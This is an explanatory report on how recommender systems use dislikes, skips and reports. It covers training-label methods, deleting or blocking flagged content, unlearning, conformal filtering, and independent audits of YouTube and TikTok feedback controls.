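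OneRec-V2 fixes this by dividing by a larger number when the reward is negative, so that the push on the score can't exceed *p*. Wang and colleagues' loss has the same fading push, although it was derived differently. Zheng and colleagues, some of whom work at Kuaishou, tested a version of the fix on Amazon review data. With one of their two recommender models, two standard methods collapsed on all three datasets, while the bounded method stayed stable. Their negative examples were items that another model had ranked low, so the experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't show how well the method works on dislikes.

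The live results for OneRec-V2 also don't show whether the −1 reward works, because the test changed the positive and negative rewards together and the published results don't include the dislike rate. When it included videos that OneRec itself had recommended, the new training raised time in the Kuaishou app by 0.227%, likes by 2.897% and comments by 6.392% over the previous version.

### Contrasting liked and disliked histories

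Instead of penalising individual items, a model can learn what separates the things a person likes from the things they don't. Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025), in *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, split each person's history into a positive and a negative sequence. One network learns to predict the next liked item and a second learns to predict the next disliked one. A third, *contrastive* term in the loss connects the two sequences:

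−log [exp(*f*₊) ÷ (exp(*f*₊) + Σ exp(*f*₋))].

Here *f*₊ is the similarity between the model's prediction and the next item the person liked, and each *f*₋ is the similarity between that prediction and an item they disliked. Reducing this term moves the prediction towards the liked item and away from the disliked ones.

The system uses only the positive network when it makes recommendations. Dislikes still influence the results because both networks share one vector per item, and training on dislikes changes those vectors. But a user's new dislike can't affect their recommendations until the model trains again.

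Ivanova and colleagues tested this on two sets of film ratings, a set of Amazon toy reviews and viewing records from the streaming service Kion. They measured how often the top ten recommendations included the next item a person liked, and subtracted how often they included the next item a person disliked. On the smaller film dataset, the full model scored 0.072. A standard model that used the whole history without distinguishing likes from dislikes scored −0.016, which means its recommendations included the disliked item slightly more often than the liked one.

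However, most of that gain came from leaving dislikes out of the training data. The same standard model scored 0.073 when it trained on liked items alone. The contrast did help the full model find more of the items people liked (17.2% against 15.9%). On the toy reviews, the full model separated likes from dislikes better than any standard model, but the best standard model found more of the liked items.

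The result for toys also depends on an odd definition of a dislike. Ivanova and colleagues counted any rating below the median as negative, and the median for toys was five stars, so even a four-star review counted as a dislike. This is a more extreme case of the shortcut that De Toni and colleagues criticise.

Newer work often uses skips as negative feedback. *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) puts skips in the same history as the positive signals and labels each signal as positive or negative, instead of using skips only as training labels.

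### Predicting dislikes with a language model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CONREC* that when a model ranks items by how much a person will like them, the bottom of the list doesn't show what they dislike, because a lack of positive feedback usually means indifference. A shop's catalogue is full of things a given customer would never buy but wouldn't mind seeing. The products that annoy people can also be similar to those they want. In one of the paper's examples, a user dislikes bulky footwear, but blocking all shoes would remove many products the user would accept.

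Their system, CoNRec, therefore predicts dislikes directly, using data from Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. It builds on Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, and represents each product by a short code derived from its title and picture. It first learns from four million multiple-choice questions, in which it has to tell the product a user marked "not interested" apart from products the same user bought.

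The next stage of training was harder to design, because the next product a person dislikes is a poor guide to what they generally dislike. Taobao already filters out things a user has disliked, so the next dislike depends heavily on what else it shows them. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that only 7% of next dislikes fell in the user's main disliked category. Including every dislike over the following seven days raised the figure to 18%, and adding products that tend to be disliked by the same people raised it to 25%. They rewarded the model for coming close to any item in this expanded set, and penalised it for coming close to products the user later responded to positively.

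Adding each user's positive history to their dislikes reduced an earlier language-model recommender's hit rate by 45%, apparently because the much longer list of positive interactions obscured the dislikes. CoNRec avoids this by training in three steps, first on three days of dislikes, then on all dislikes, and only then on the full history.

| Test | Best earlier method | CoNRec |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 20 predicted products is disliked within seven days | 3.9% | 4.4% |
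| Picks the disliked product out of 20 that the user saw | 34.5% | 69.5% |

The second result is impressive, since guessing would give 5%. But each test question contains exactly one disliked product, and most real pages contain none. Suppose people reject one product in 1,000, and a filter catches 70% of those products but wrongly removes 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 products, it would remove 70 that people would have rejected and 4,995 that they wouldn't. Chen, Wu and colleagues propose using CoNRec as such a filter, but they have tested it only on past data.

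### How much should one dislike count?

Wang and colleagues say that the weight *w* should depend on how strong the signal is, how common it is, and how large its loss is compared with that of the positive labels. They don't publish the weights they chose.

Equal weights would achieve little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 likes and one dislike and gives each of these items a probability of 1%. Each like pushes its item up with a strength of 0.99, or 990 in total, while the dislike pushes its item down with a strength of 0.01. Weighting the dislike by 1,000 raises its push to 10. But if the model had given the disliked item a probability of 50%, the same weight would produce a push of 500, about as much as 505 likes. Since similar items share much of that push, one dislike could suppress a whole topic.

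Treating a skip as a dislike is often a mistake. *Dual-interest Factorization-heads Attention for Sequential Recommendation* gives the example of a basketball fan who skips a basketball video after watching a lot of them. The fan has had enough for now, and a model that treats the skip as a dislike of basketball will wrongly predict that the fan won't want to watch it tomorrow.

In experiments that varied the strength of negative feedback, a moderate strength mostly worked best. On the smaller film dataset, Ivanova and colleagues got the best results when the loss for predicting dislikes had between 0.1 and 0.35 times the weight of the loss for predicting likes. Above about 0.55, adding the dislike loss stopped helping. These weights don't carry over to a platform where dislikes are rare, because 42% of the ratings in that dataset counted as negative.

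Mei and colleagues varied the share of comparison songs that a listener had skipped or disliked, with random songs making up the rest. Accuracy stopped improving at a share of about 30%, and diversity peaked between 20% and 60%, depending on the dataset. They chose 40% for a one-week test on eight million Pandora listeners, in which completed plays rose by 0.8%, the rate of thumbs-up by 2.4%, and the number of different artists per station by 0.7%. The system it was tested against was of another type and didn't use each listener's own negative feedback, so the test doesn't show how much of the change came from the 40% share.

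### Do platforms train on reports?

No public result appears to test reports as training labels separately from other negative feedback. The experiments above all use dislikes, skips, low ratings or "not interested". X's ranking model predicts reports separately, so X presumably trains on them, but it has not published an experiment that shows the effect. Researchers can't measure that effect with Kuaishou's public log because it combines reports with "do not recommend" requests.

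The closest example of a recommender trained to avoid what people reject is a TikTok system described in *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers placed short surveys in the feed that asked whether a video was suitable for TikTok and, if not, whether it was, for example, sexual, hateful, violent or just uninteresting. They trained a model to predict the answers and added its predictions to the ranking score. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, although the model was trained to predict survey answers rather than reports or dislikes.

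Some people are much more likely to answer surveys than others. Yu and colleagues correct for this by predicting each person's chance of answering and dividing the weight of their answer by it, so an answer from someone with a 10% chance counts ten times as much as one from someone certain to answer. Reports would be harder to correct. TikTok can tell when someone has ignored a survey and leave that case out of the training data, but it has no record of people who objected to a video and didn't report it.

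## When should flagged content be removed from the training data or from the feed?

Negative training labels are useful only if the rejected items stay in the log. A platform might prefer to remove flagged content altogether, but "removing" can refer to any of three operations:

- *Deletion* takes an item's interactions out of the training log, so the next model doesn't learn from them.
- *Relabelling* keeps the interactions but marks them as negative examples.
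- *Blocking* keeps the item out of the feed, whatever score the model gives it.

### The three operations on a small log

Suppose a video service has logged 30 showings. One person watched the dangerous stunt to the end and then flagged it.

| Videos | Showings | Watched to the end | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous stunt | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless stunts | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking | 20 | 11 | 0 |

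A very simple model predicts that people will finish a new video as often as they finished earlier videos on the same topic. Its prediction for a new cooking video is a 55% completion rate. Its prediction for a new stunt video depends on how the service handles the flagged stunt video.

| What the service does | Prediction for a new stunt | Can the flagged stunt still appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% | Yes |
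| Blocks it | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% | No |
| Relabels only the showing that led to the flag | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | Yes |
| Deletes all six showings | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% | Yes |
| Relabels all six showings | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% | Yes |

Blocking doesn't change the model, so a new upload of an equally dangerous stunt scores 70% and ranks above the cooking video. Deletion lowers the prediction here only because the harmless stunts were less popular. If people had finished all four harmless stunts, deletion would have raised the prediction from 90% to 100%.

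Relabelling all six showings has the largest effect, but it also pushes down the harmless stunts. A better model could learn to distinguish the dangerous ones, for example by recognising footage of people hanging off roofs. Training it to do this would require the dangerous examples, which deletion would remove.

Relabelling also makes the prediction inaccurate, because people finish stunt videos far more often than 20% of the time. The service can avoid this by keeping the viewing data unchanged and training a model to predict violations or objections separately. The ranking formula then subtracts that prediction, as X's formula does with reports.

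### The arguments for and against deletion

The main argument for deletion is that every completed view of the dangerous stunt trains the model to recommend similar videos. *Semantics-Aware Denoising* (2026) describes a similar loop for clickbait. Misleading titles attract clicks, the model learns to predict those clicks, and its poor recommendations lead to more accidental and exploratory clicks.

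Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, measured how much misleading clicks can harm recommendations. They trained a news recommender with and without clicks on articles that readers left within ten seconds, then tested it on articles that had held readers' attention. Including the short clicks reduced recall, the share of relevant articles that appeared in the top 20 recommendations, by 24%. In a similar test on books, including purchases that buyers rated below three stars reduced recall by 10%.

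Neither test involved content that broke a rule, and the argument is weaker for rule-breaking content that people like. Someone who watches a pirated film to the end has given an accurate signal of their taste. Deleting that signal will probably make the model worse at predicting what they watch, though the platform may accept that for legal or ethical reasons.

No platform appears to have published a test of excluding violating content from its recommender's training data. The closest public evidence is Google's experiment, in which dropping disliked items from the model's input reduced dislikes only about a third as much as marking them and training on them.

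Deletion also makes false flags more harmful. In the small log, one flag would erase five completed views. If some viewers flag gay kisses but not straight ones, as in the *EastEnders* case, deletion would erase the evidence that other people enjoyed those scenes, and the model would learn less about those people's tastes. Relabelling every view would be worse, because it would record them as having rejected something they liked.

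What to do with flagged content depends on what is wrong with it. If spammers faked the interactions, the platform should delete those interactions from the training data, because they don't reflect anyone's taste. If moderators confirm that an item breaks the rules, the platform should block it from everyone's feed but keep it as a training example for a model that predicts violations. A single unconfirmed flag justifies labeling the item as a negative example for the user who flagged it, and perhaps blocking it from that user's feed.

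### Finding misleading interactions without flags

Because flags are so rare, researchers have looked for ways to detect misleading interactions from the log alone. This is called *denoising*. Wang, Feng and colleagues noticed that early in training, a model has a higher loss on misleading clicks than on genuine ones, because genuine preferences tend to follow patterns that are easier to learn. Later the model memorises both kinds and the difference disappears.

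They used this difference in two ways. The *truncated loss* drops the positive examples with the highest loss, starting with none and increasing the share to a fixed limit. The *reweighted loss* keeps every example but multiplies its loss by *p*^β, where *p* is the model's predicted probability of the interaction. With β = 0.2, a click with a predicted probability of 90% keeps 98% of its weight, while one with a predicted probability of 1% keeps 40%.

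Across three models and three datasets, the two methods improved accuracy by an average of 2% to 14%, depending on the model and method. The truncated loss also discarded a lot of good data. In the run that Wang, Feng and colleagues examined, it discarded nearly half of the misleading purchases, but they made up only about 10% of what it discarded. Random deletion would have been about half as precise.

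Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, explain one reason for these mistakes. A model has few examples of people enjoying a niche item, so it may have a high loss on those examples even when they are genuine. A denoising method that treats high loss as a sign of noise then shifts training further towards popular items.

Their solution is to trust the denoiser less for unpopular items. If the denoiser gives an interaction the weight *w*, they use

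(1 − *s*) + *s* × *w*,

where *s* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the item's popularity. With *w* = 0.4, an interaction with the most popular item keeps a weight of 0.4, while one with a niche item whose *s* is 0.1 gets 0.94. They compared this with six earlier denoising methods, including on restaurant reviews from Yelp.

| Recall in the top 50 on Yelp | GMF, a simpler model | LightGCN, a graph-based model |
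|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 8.6% | 12.2% |
| Best earlier denoising method | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Popularity-aware denoising | 9.7% | 11.4% |

The graph-based model did best with no denoising. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it already smooths out some noise by combining information from neighbouring users and items. They report single estimates without testing how much the results vary between runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

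New items cause the same problem, because a model has a high loss on almost anything it hasn't learned about yet. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation*, describe how Kuaishou adjusts labels on new videos instead of deleting them. The system finds established videos with similar content and predicts how much the viewer would like those. It then mixes the prediction with what the viewer did:

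corrected label = *w* × prediction + (1 − *w*) × observed label.

The weight *w* on the model's prediction is higher when the video has few interactions and the observed label is far from that prediction. If someone skips a new video (label 0) for which the model predicted 0.8, and *w* is one third, the corrected label is about 0.27. The system always gives the observed label more than half the weight.

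In a five-day test in January 2025, watch time on new videos rose by 2.9% and short views fell by 2.0%. Chen, Huang and colleagues don't give results for reports or dislikes. The method would be risky to apply to deliberate objections, because it assumes that people like videos similar to those they already like. It would have partly discounted the objection of the woman who liked food and animals but objected to the video of grilled rabbits.

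*Semantics-Aware Denoising* has a related weakness. It gives less weight to clicks that don't fit a person's past interests, so a technology reader's first click on a fashion item looks like a mistake. That may be right for clickbait, but it could also make new interests harder to discover.

Researchers can't easily check such guesses because, as *ANCHOR* (2026) points out, logs rarely record which interactions were misleading. *ANCHOR* therefore simulates users and generates misleading interactions with known labels. How well this works depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

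Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evidence Before Sampling* that the lack of a purchase isn't enough to label a product as unwanted, since the customer may never have seen it. Their system infers a negative label from the behaviour of similar customers only when there are enough observed cases and the purchase rate for that product is low. On a business dataset with nine products, 94.9% of the labels it inferred were correct. A platform could apply the same standard before turning one person's flag into a negative label for everyone who watched the video.

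Denoising is unlikely to find violating content that has an enthusiastic audience. If the same people reliably watch a certain kind of hoax, the model will predict those views with low loss, so a denoiser will treat them as some of the cleanest data in the log.

### Making a trained model forget

Deleting rows from a log doesn't change a model already trained on them. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. The companies' models reflect deletions only after the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can take up to a day. *Recommendation unlearning* is meant to remove the influence of past data without retraining the whole model.

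RecEraser, a system from 2022, limits how much of the model needs retraining. It works in four steps, which *Recommendation Unlearning via Matrix Correction* (2023) describes:

1. Divide the training data into balanced groups that keep similar users or items together.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Train another component to combine their predictions.
4. After a deletion, retrain only the affected group's model and the component that combines them.

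According to *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024), earlier systems divided the data at random, which separated users whose similar tastes could help the model. A later system, UltraRE, reduced the computation needed for both the grouping and combining steps.

Training a separate model on each group of data works well when a person wants their own data deleted, since that data may all be in one group. A flagged video is harder to remove if the system groups data by user. For example, if there are ten groups and a popular video has viewers in all of them, deleting the video means retraining all ten models.

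Approximate methods adjust the trained model directly. They estimate how its parameters would have differed without the deleted rows:

new parameters ≈ old parameters + *H*⁻¹*g*.

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss on the deleted rows, and *H* describes how sharply the loss on the remaining rows curves. In the small log, the model has one parameter for stunts, 0.7, which minimises the sum of ½(0.7 − *y*)² over the ten showings, with *y* = 1 for a finished view and 0 otherwise. For the six showings of the flagged stunt, *g* = 6 × 0.7 − 5 = −0.8. The four remaining showings give *H* = 4. The new parameter is

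0.7 + (−0.8 ÷ 4) = 0.5,

the same 50% that retraining on the four remaining showings gave. The match is exact because this loss is a simple quadratic. For a neural network, the method gives only an approximation, and the calculation can be slow. *Obliviate* (2026) notes that one of the most faithful versions, IFRU, needs a lot of memory.

Lubitzsch and colleagues tested seven approximate methods on nine recommendation models and nine datasets. In one scenario, they added fake interactions equal to 1% of the training data, then tried to remove the influence of those interactions. On one shopping dataset, the SCIF method matched the accuracy of full retraining to within 0.02%, while with another method the model lost almost all of its accuracy.

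In a second scenario, which resembles flagging more closely, users asked the system to forget their interactions with a sensitive category, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction. On grocery data from Instacart, the share of these users with a sensitive product in their top 20 recommendations was 23 percentage points higher with even the best unlearning method than with full retraining. On film ratings, most methods came within about 1.5 points of retraining.

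Lubitzsch and colleagues judged a method of deleting data from a trained model ready for use if it was at least 1,000 times faster than retraining and about as effective. Most methods failed to meet one or both criteria. Many also got worse with repeated deletion requests, which is a serious problem for a platform that receives flags all day. An earlier benchmark, *CURE4Rec* (2024), found that recommendations gradually become less accurate as the share of deleted data grows.

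*Making Recommender Systems Forget* (2022) proposes using unlearning to improve recommendations as well as to protect privacy. Unlearning could help a platform quickly undo the effects of spam, but even perfect unlearning only returns the model to the state it would have been in without the flagged item. In the small log, the prediction for the next dangerous stunt would be 50% rather than 20%.

### Blocking with a guarantee

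A filter in front of the feed works immediately and doesn't require retraining, but it's hard to decide how strict to make it. De Toni and colleagues set the threshold with *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that keeps the average share of flagged items below a chosen limit.

The filter gives each candidate a score, such as its predicted relevance or the probability that the user won't flag it. It removes candidates that score below a threshold λ, and the recommender shows the best of the rest. To choose λ, the platform takes *n* users whose flags it already knows, called the *calibration set*. For each possible threshold, it calculates what share of each user's list they flagged, and averages these shares to get *R*(λ). It then picks the lowest λ for which

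*n* ÷ (*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit.

Suppose there are 19 calibration users and the limit is 10%.

| Threshold | Average flagged share | Left side of the rule | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 24% | No |
| 0.4 | 10% | 14.5% | No |
| 0.6 | 5% | 9.75% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2% | 6.9% | Yes |

The platform picks 0.6, the least strict threshold in the table that passes. A threshold of 0.4 fails even though its average is exactly 10%, because the rule adds an imaginary twentieth user who flags everything. The rule includes this user in case the next real user is much harder to please than the first 19.

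Because of that allowance, a low limit requires many calibration users. With 19, the left side can't go below 5%, even if nobody flagged anything. To promise a flagged share of at most 1 in 1,000, a platform needs at least 999 calibration users, and with exactly 999, a single flag would put it over the limit.

The mathematics also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the flagged share, but it can, as in an example from De Toni and colleagues. A recommender gives video D a score of 5 and videos A, B and C a score of 1, and the user would flag only D. Showing all four gives a flagged share of 25%, but raising the threshold to 2 removes the three acceptable videos and increases the share to 100%. The usual solution is to use, for each threshold, the highest flagged share at that threshold or any stricter one. In this example, a limit of 10% would then force the filter to remove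 everything.

### Filling the gaps with familiar videos

To avoid short or empty lists, De Toni and colleagues add videos that the user has already watched for longer than a set minimum and did not flag. These compete with the remaining candidates for places in the list. The guarantee then also depends on the assumption that the user won't flag these videos the second time.

The replacements can lower the flagged share without removing any unwanted videos. Suppose a filtered list has 14 videos, one of which the user would flag, so the flagged share is 7.1%. Adding four familiar videos lowers it to 1 in 18, or 5.6%, but the user still sees the unwanted video.

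De Toni and colleagues tested both versions, removing videos and replacing them, on part of the KuaiRand data, with 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and lists of 20. In their main experiments, the flagged share stayed within the limit for all four scoring models. Removing videos without replacing them often cut more than necessary, and ranking quality fell sharply as the limit got stricter. Replacing them preserved more of the quality, but both versions lost some relevant new videos.

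The minimum watch time was essential. When any unflagged video could be a replacement, users' later flags pushed the share above the limit. Requiring that the user had watched at least some of the video fixed this. Requiring half or all of it left fewer replacements, so the lists became shorter.

The two scoring models that were trained on flags needed more replacements than the two that did not use them. De Toni and colleagues think flags were too rare for the models to learn much from them. Adding flags to the training data does not necessarily make a model filter better.

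### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if future users and videos resemble those in the calibration set. De Toni and colleagues split one month's interactions at random, so their main test largely met this condition. A real platform would have to calibrate on past data and apply the threshold to new videos, perhaps after a change to the recommender or the report button. A more visible button could double the flagged share without any change in the videos. De Toni and colleagues recommend updating the threshold regularly, but platforms can only correct for a change after it has happened.

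The method also counts every unflagged video as acceptable. If people flag one in 20 of the videos they don't want, a feed where 0.5% of videos are flagged contains about 10% unwanted videos. The platform could meet a stricter limit by making the flag button harder to find. The guarantee is even weaker for violating content that viewers enjoy.

Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only an average. Under a 10% limit, a platform could give 90 out of 100 people lists with nothing they would flag and the other ten lists in which they would flag every item. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (2026), which uses a related method, also warns that its guarantee doesn't protect every user or hold for every calibration set. An unlucky sample of users can produce a threshold that is too lenient.

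De Toni and colleagues found that users who flagged a lot disproportionately influenced the single threshold, which could make it stricter than necessary for everyone else. People who rarely flag anything may therefore lose videos because of other people's objections. A personal threshold would be fairer, but most people give too little feedback to calibrate one.

### Blocked items produce no new evidence

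Once a platform blocks a flagged item, nobody can watch it, so the platform can't learn from viewers' enjoyment that the flag was a mistake. The same is true when it blocks everything in a category the user has disliked, which Chen, Wu and colleagues say many platforms do. The log then contains no positive reactions to that category that could lead a model trained on it to reverse the decision.

Kuaishou's data are a rare record of what happens when flagged videos aren't permanently blocked. When people saw a video they had already flagged, they flagged it again about 70% of the time. The other 30% suggests that a first flag is not always a lasting judgement, though some people may have stopped flagging because they thought it was pointless, not because they had changed their minds.

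For content that is merely unwanted, a platform could let blocks expire or occasionally show a person one item from a blocked category to see how they react. It shouldn't test suspected violations on users, but it could have moderators review a random sample of blocked items, including some blocked only because they resembled flagged ones, and restore any that are acceptable.

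## Does the feed change after someone objects?

People who press "not interested" on a video usually expect to see fewer videos like it. Checking whether this happens is hard because it requires knowing what the feed would have shown them if they hadn't pressed the button.

### Why logs cannot answer the question

A platform's log records what each person saw before and after an objection. People who objected were a minority in the Kuaishou data that De Toni and colleagues analysed, and people who object differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can hide an objection's effect. Suppose a keen viewer of political videos would normally get 30 of them in every 100 recommendations, and a dislike cuts this to 20. Someone who rarely watches politics gets five and never dislikes any. In the log, the person who disliked a political video gets four times as many political videos as the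 person who didn't, even though the dislike cut the number by a third.

Comparing the same person's feed before and after an objection doesn't show whether the objection caused any change. Someone who dislikes a prank video will probably start skipping pranks too, and the skips alone might remove pranks from the feed. People may also object just when a topic is unusually common in their feed, and it might have become less common anyway.

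Wang and colleagues therefore argue that log analysis can't isolate a recommender's response to an objection. Researchers have to compare two histories that are identical, or at least alike on average, except for the objection.

### A simulation inside Google

Wang and colleagues made this comparison for the retrieval model they had trained on dislikes. Simulated users reacted at random to 49 recommended items. The researchers then split each history in two at the 50th item. In one branch the user watched the item for a long time, and in the other the user watched it for just as long and then disliked it.

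They then looked at the model's next recommendations in each branch and calculated what share came from the same creator as the 50th item, or from the same cluster of similar content. The response to the dislike is

(share with the dislike − share without it) ÷ share without it.

| Retrieval model | Change in similar content | Change in items by the same creator |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores dislikes | None | None |
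| Has dislikes in its input | −22.7% | −22.8% |
| Also uses dislikes as training labels | −60.8% | −64.1% |

These are averages over 2,000 simulations. If 20 of the next 100 recommendations would otherwise have come from the same creator, the last model would recommend about seven from that creator.

These effects are much larger than the 2.44% fall in dislikes in Google's live test, but the results are compatible. The simulation measured how one model responded to one dislike, leaving out the later stages of the live system that also respond to dislikes. The live rate also counted people's first dislike of a topic, which no response to earlier dislikes could have prevented. Using dislikes only as model input cut similar recommendations by almost a quarter in the simulation but didn't significantly reduce dislikes in the live test, so a recommender can respond to objections without noticeably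 reducing how often people object.

The simulation covers only the recommendations that immediately follow the dislike, and its simulated users react at random, unlike real people. Outsiders can't run it because they can't feed invented histories to a platform's model, so they have to experiment on the finished product with volunteers or fake accounts.

### Volunteers' browsers on YouTube

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the largest independent experiment on YouTube's controls. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. For a control group,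 it sent nothing.

The control group deals with the problem in the logs because its members objected to videos just as the others did, but YouTube never received the objections they made with this button.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* covers 22,722 YouTube users who took part from December 2021 to June 2022, 6,147 of whom rejected at least one video. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. Research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla reports that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, a dislike 12% and "not interested" 11%.

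The percentages are relative to a fairly small share of bad recommendations, which Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates at about 2.3% of the control group's later recommendations. If the percentages held across all recommendations, "don't recommend channel" would reduce 23 bad recommendations in 1,000 to 13, and "not interested" would reduce them to about 20. They may not, because the assistants mostly judged pairs that Mozilla had selected with the help of a model rather than at random.

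Mozilla's experiment found some effect for every control, so Mozilla goes too far when it says in its summary that people are right to feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all. Not all the volunteers felt that way, either. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3% of those surveyed saw no change, 27.6% stopped getting the unwanted recommendations, and 23% had a mixed experience.

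YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard of success. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez, quoted by Deccan Herald, said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. She also said the report didn't account for how YouTube's systems work.

YouTube's reply is partly convincing. One volunteer rejected a Fox News clip of Tucker Carlson on Justin Trudeau, and Mozilla counted a later Carlson clip on transgender people as a bad recommendation. The volunteer might have been tired of Carlson, or only of Trudeau. The reply is less convincing for the volunteer who rejected a video of a cow trembling in pain, with an image of its discoloured hoof, and got another graphic hoof video two months later.

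In Mozilla's study, YouTube sometimes recommended channels that volunteers had blocked. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" reduced this to about 0.1%, though the button's name implies it should be zero. Mozilla admits that some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through search, but doubts that this explains every case.

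### Scripted accounts on YouTube

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got much better results from "not interested". They used *sock puppets*, accounts that a script operates to imitate real users. In August 2022, 139 of these accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right. Each account then repeated one action 40 times. The "not interested" accounts, for example, pressed that button on the first homepage video about their topic, or refreshed the page if there wasn't one.

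The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a video before and after these actions. "Not interested" reduced the topic's share of the homepage by an average of 88% across the four topics. The share of videos from the political right fell from 26% to 2%, and the share from the political left fell from 28% to 10%. The topic's share didn't fall on the accounts that only refreshed the homepage.

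| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | US adult YouTube users who knew the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones | 94% |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% | 56% |

None of the controls significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. For "not interested", the average fall there was 9%.

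Each combination of topic and control had only five accounts, which gave 50 homepage recommendations at each stage. With samples this small, even a fall from 20% to 4% after accounts disliked alt-right videos wasn't statistically significant. The result for "not interested" is more reliable, because the fall was significant for all four topics.

### Why the two audits disagree

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's experiment but the most effective in Liu and colleagues'. The number of clicks probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues' scripted accounts could each press the button up to 40 times within a few hours, always against the same topic. Mozilla's volunteers, counting only those who rejected at least one video, rejected about five each on average over up to seven months, and the videos could be on different topics. Neither team varied the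 number of clicks between groups, so this explanation is untested.

The scripted accounts also had no viewing history beyond the 40 videos, and played nothing else while pressing "not interested". A real person has a longer history and may keep watching similar videos. Mozilla acknowledges that such viewing might justify some of the recommendations it counted as bad. Mozilla's volunteers, including those in the control group, could also use YouTube's own buttons, which would have reduced the differences between the groups.

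The two teams also measured similarity differently. Liu and colleagues labelled whole channels, so any video from an alt-right channel counted as alt-right, even a music video. "Don't recommend channel" scored poorly on this measure because it mostly removed the blocked channels but left others on the same topic. After accounts used the button, blocked channels made up at most 2% of the homepage, while other channels on the same topic made up 16% to 24%. Mozilla compared pairs of videos and found that the button also reduced similar recommendations from channels the volunteer hadn't blocked.

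Both teams found that the controls work better on the homepage than beside a video, and Mozilla's main figures combine results from both places. The controls probably work less well beside a video because YouTube can use that video to choose recommendations. Liu and colleagues opened the same on-topic video each time, so related recommendations were to be expected. They advise people who want to get rid of a topic to stop watching videos about it.

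Their results also qualify YouTube's reply to Mozilla. Whatever the company intends, persistent use of "not interested" removed all alt-right recommendations from the accounts' homepages and left only one antitheist recommendation in 50.

### Many people don't know the controls

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who had used YouTube, and weighted the answers by age and gender to represent the country's adult users. About 44% didn't know that "not interested" existed. Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, but it was one of the less effective controls in both audits.

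Among people who knew about "not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had pressed it to get rid of them, compared with 38% for the dislike button. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5, below the 4.1 for "don't recommend channel". Perhaps people notice more easily when a channel disappears than when a topic becomes rarer.

People give more feedback when the button for it is more visible. Mozilla hid its "Stop Recommending" button from one group of volunteers, who could still use YouTube's own controls. That group gave about 37 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 80 among volunteers who saw the button. A few very active people made that difference statistically uncertain, but among volunteers who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 23 and 50, and the difference was significant.

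Better feedback options achieve little if the recommender doesn't act on the feedback. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a live test of options that adapt to each post. The new options alone barely changed the rate of dislikes, but the rate fell by 2.74% when the system also blocked posts that matched what people had rejected.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Two scripted accounts that behave identically can still get different feeds, partly because TikTok's recommendations are somewhat random. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, reduced this problem by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages the TikTok app sent about what an account had watched, then sent the same messages on behalf of new accounts. In a check, four clones got about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

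The researchers studied cooking, fitness and sports betting. For each topic, they first had an account search for it and watch 25 of the results. The account then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The topic made up 44.5% of the 200 videos for cooking, 38% for fitness and 44.5% for sports betting. For accounts that skipped everything, the shares were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for each of the other topics.

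A preliminary test used six clones of a cooking account, two for each way of reacting to cooking videos.

| Reaction to cooking videos | Cooking videos in the next 200 | Change from watching |
|---|---|---|
| Watch them | 30.5% | – |
| Skip them within two seconds | 16% | −47.5% |
| Watch them, then press "Not Interested" | 4.75% | −84.4% |

Clicking "Not Interested" reduced cooking videos to about the level seen by an account with no history, even though these accounts had watched each video before clicking. TikTok evidently gave the button more weight than the viewing.

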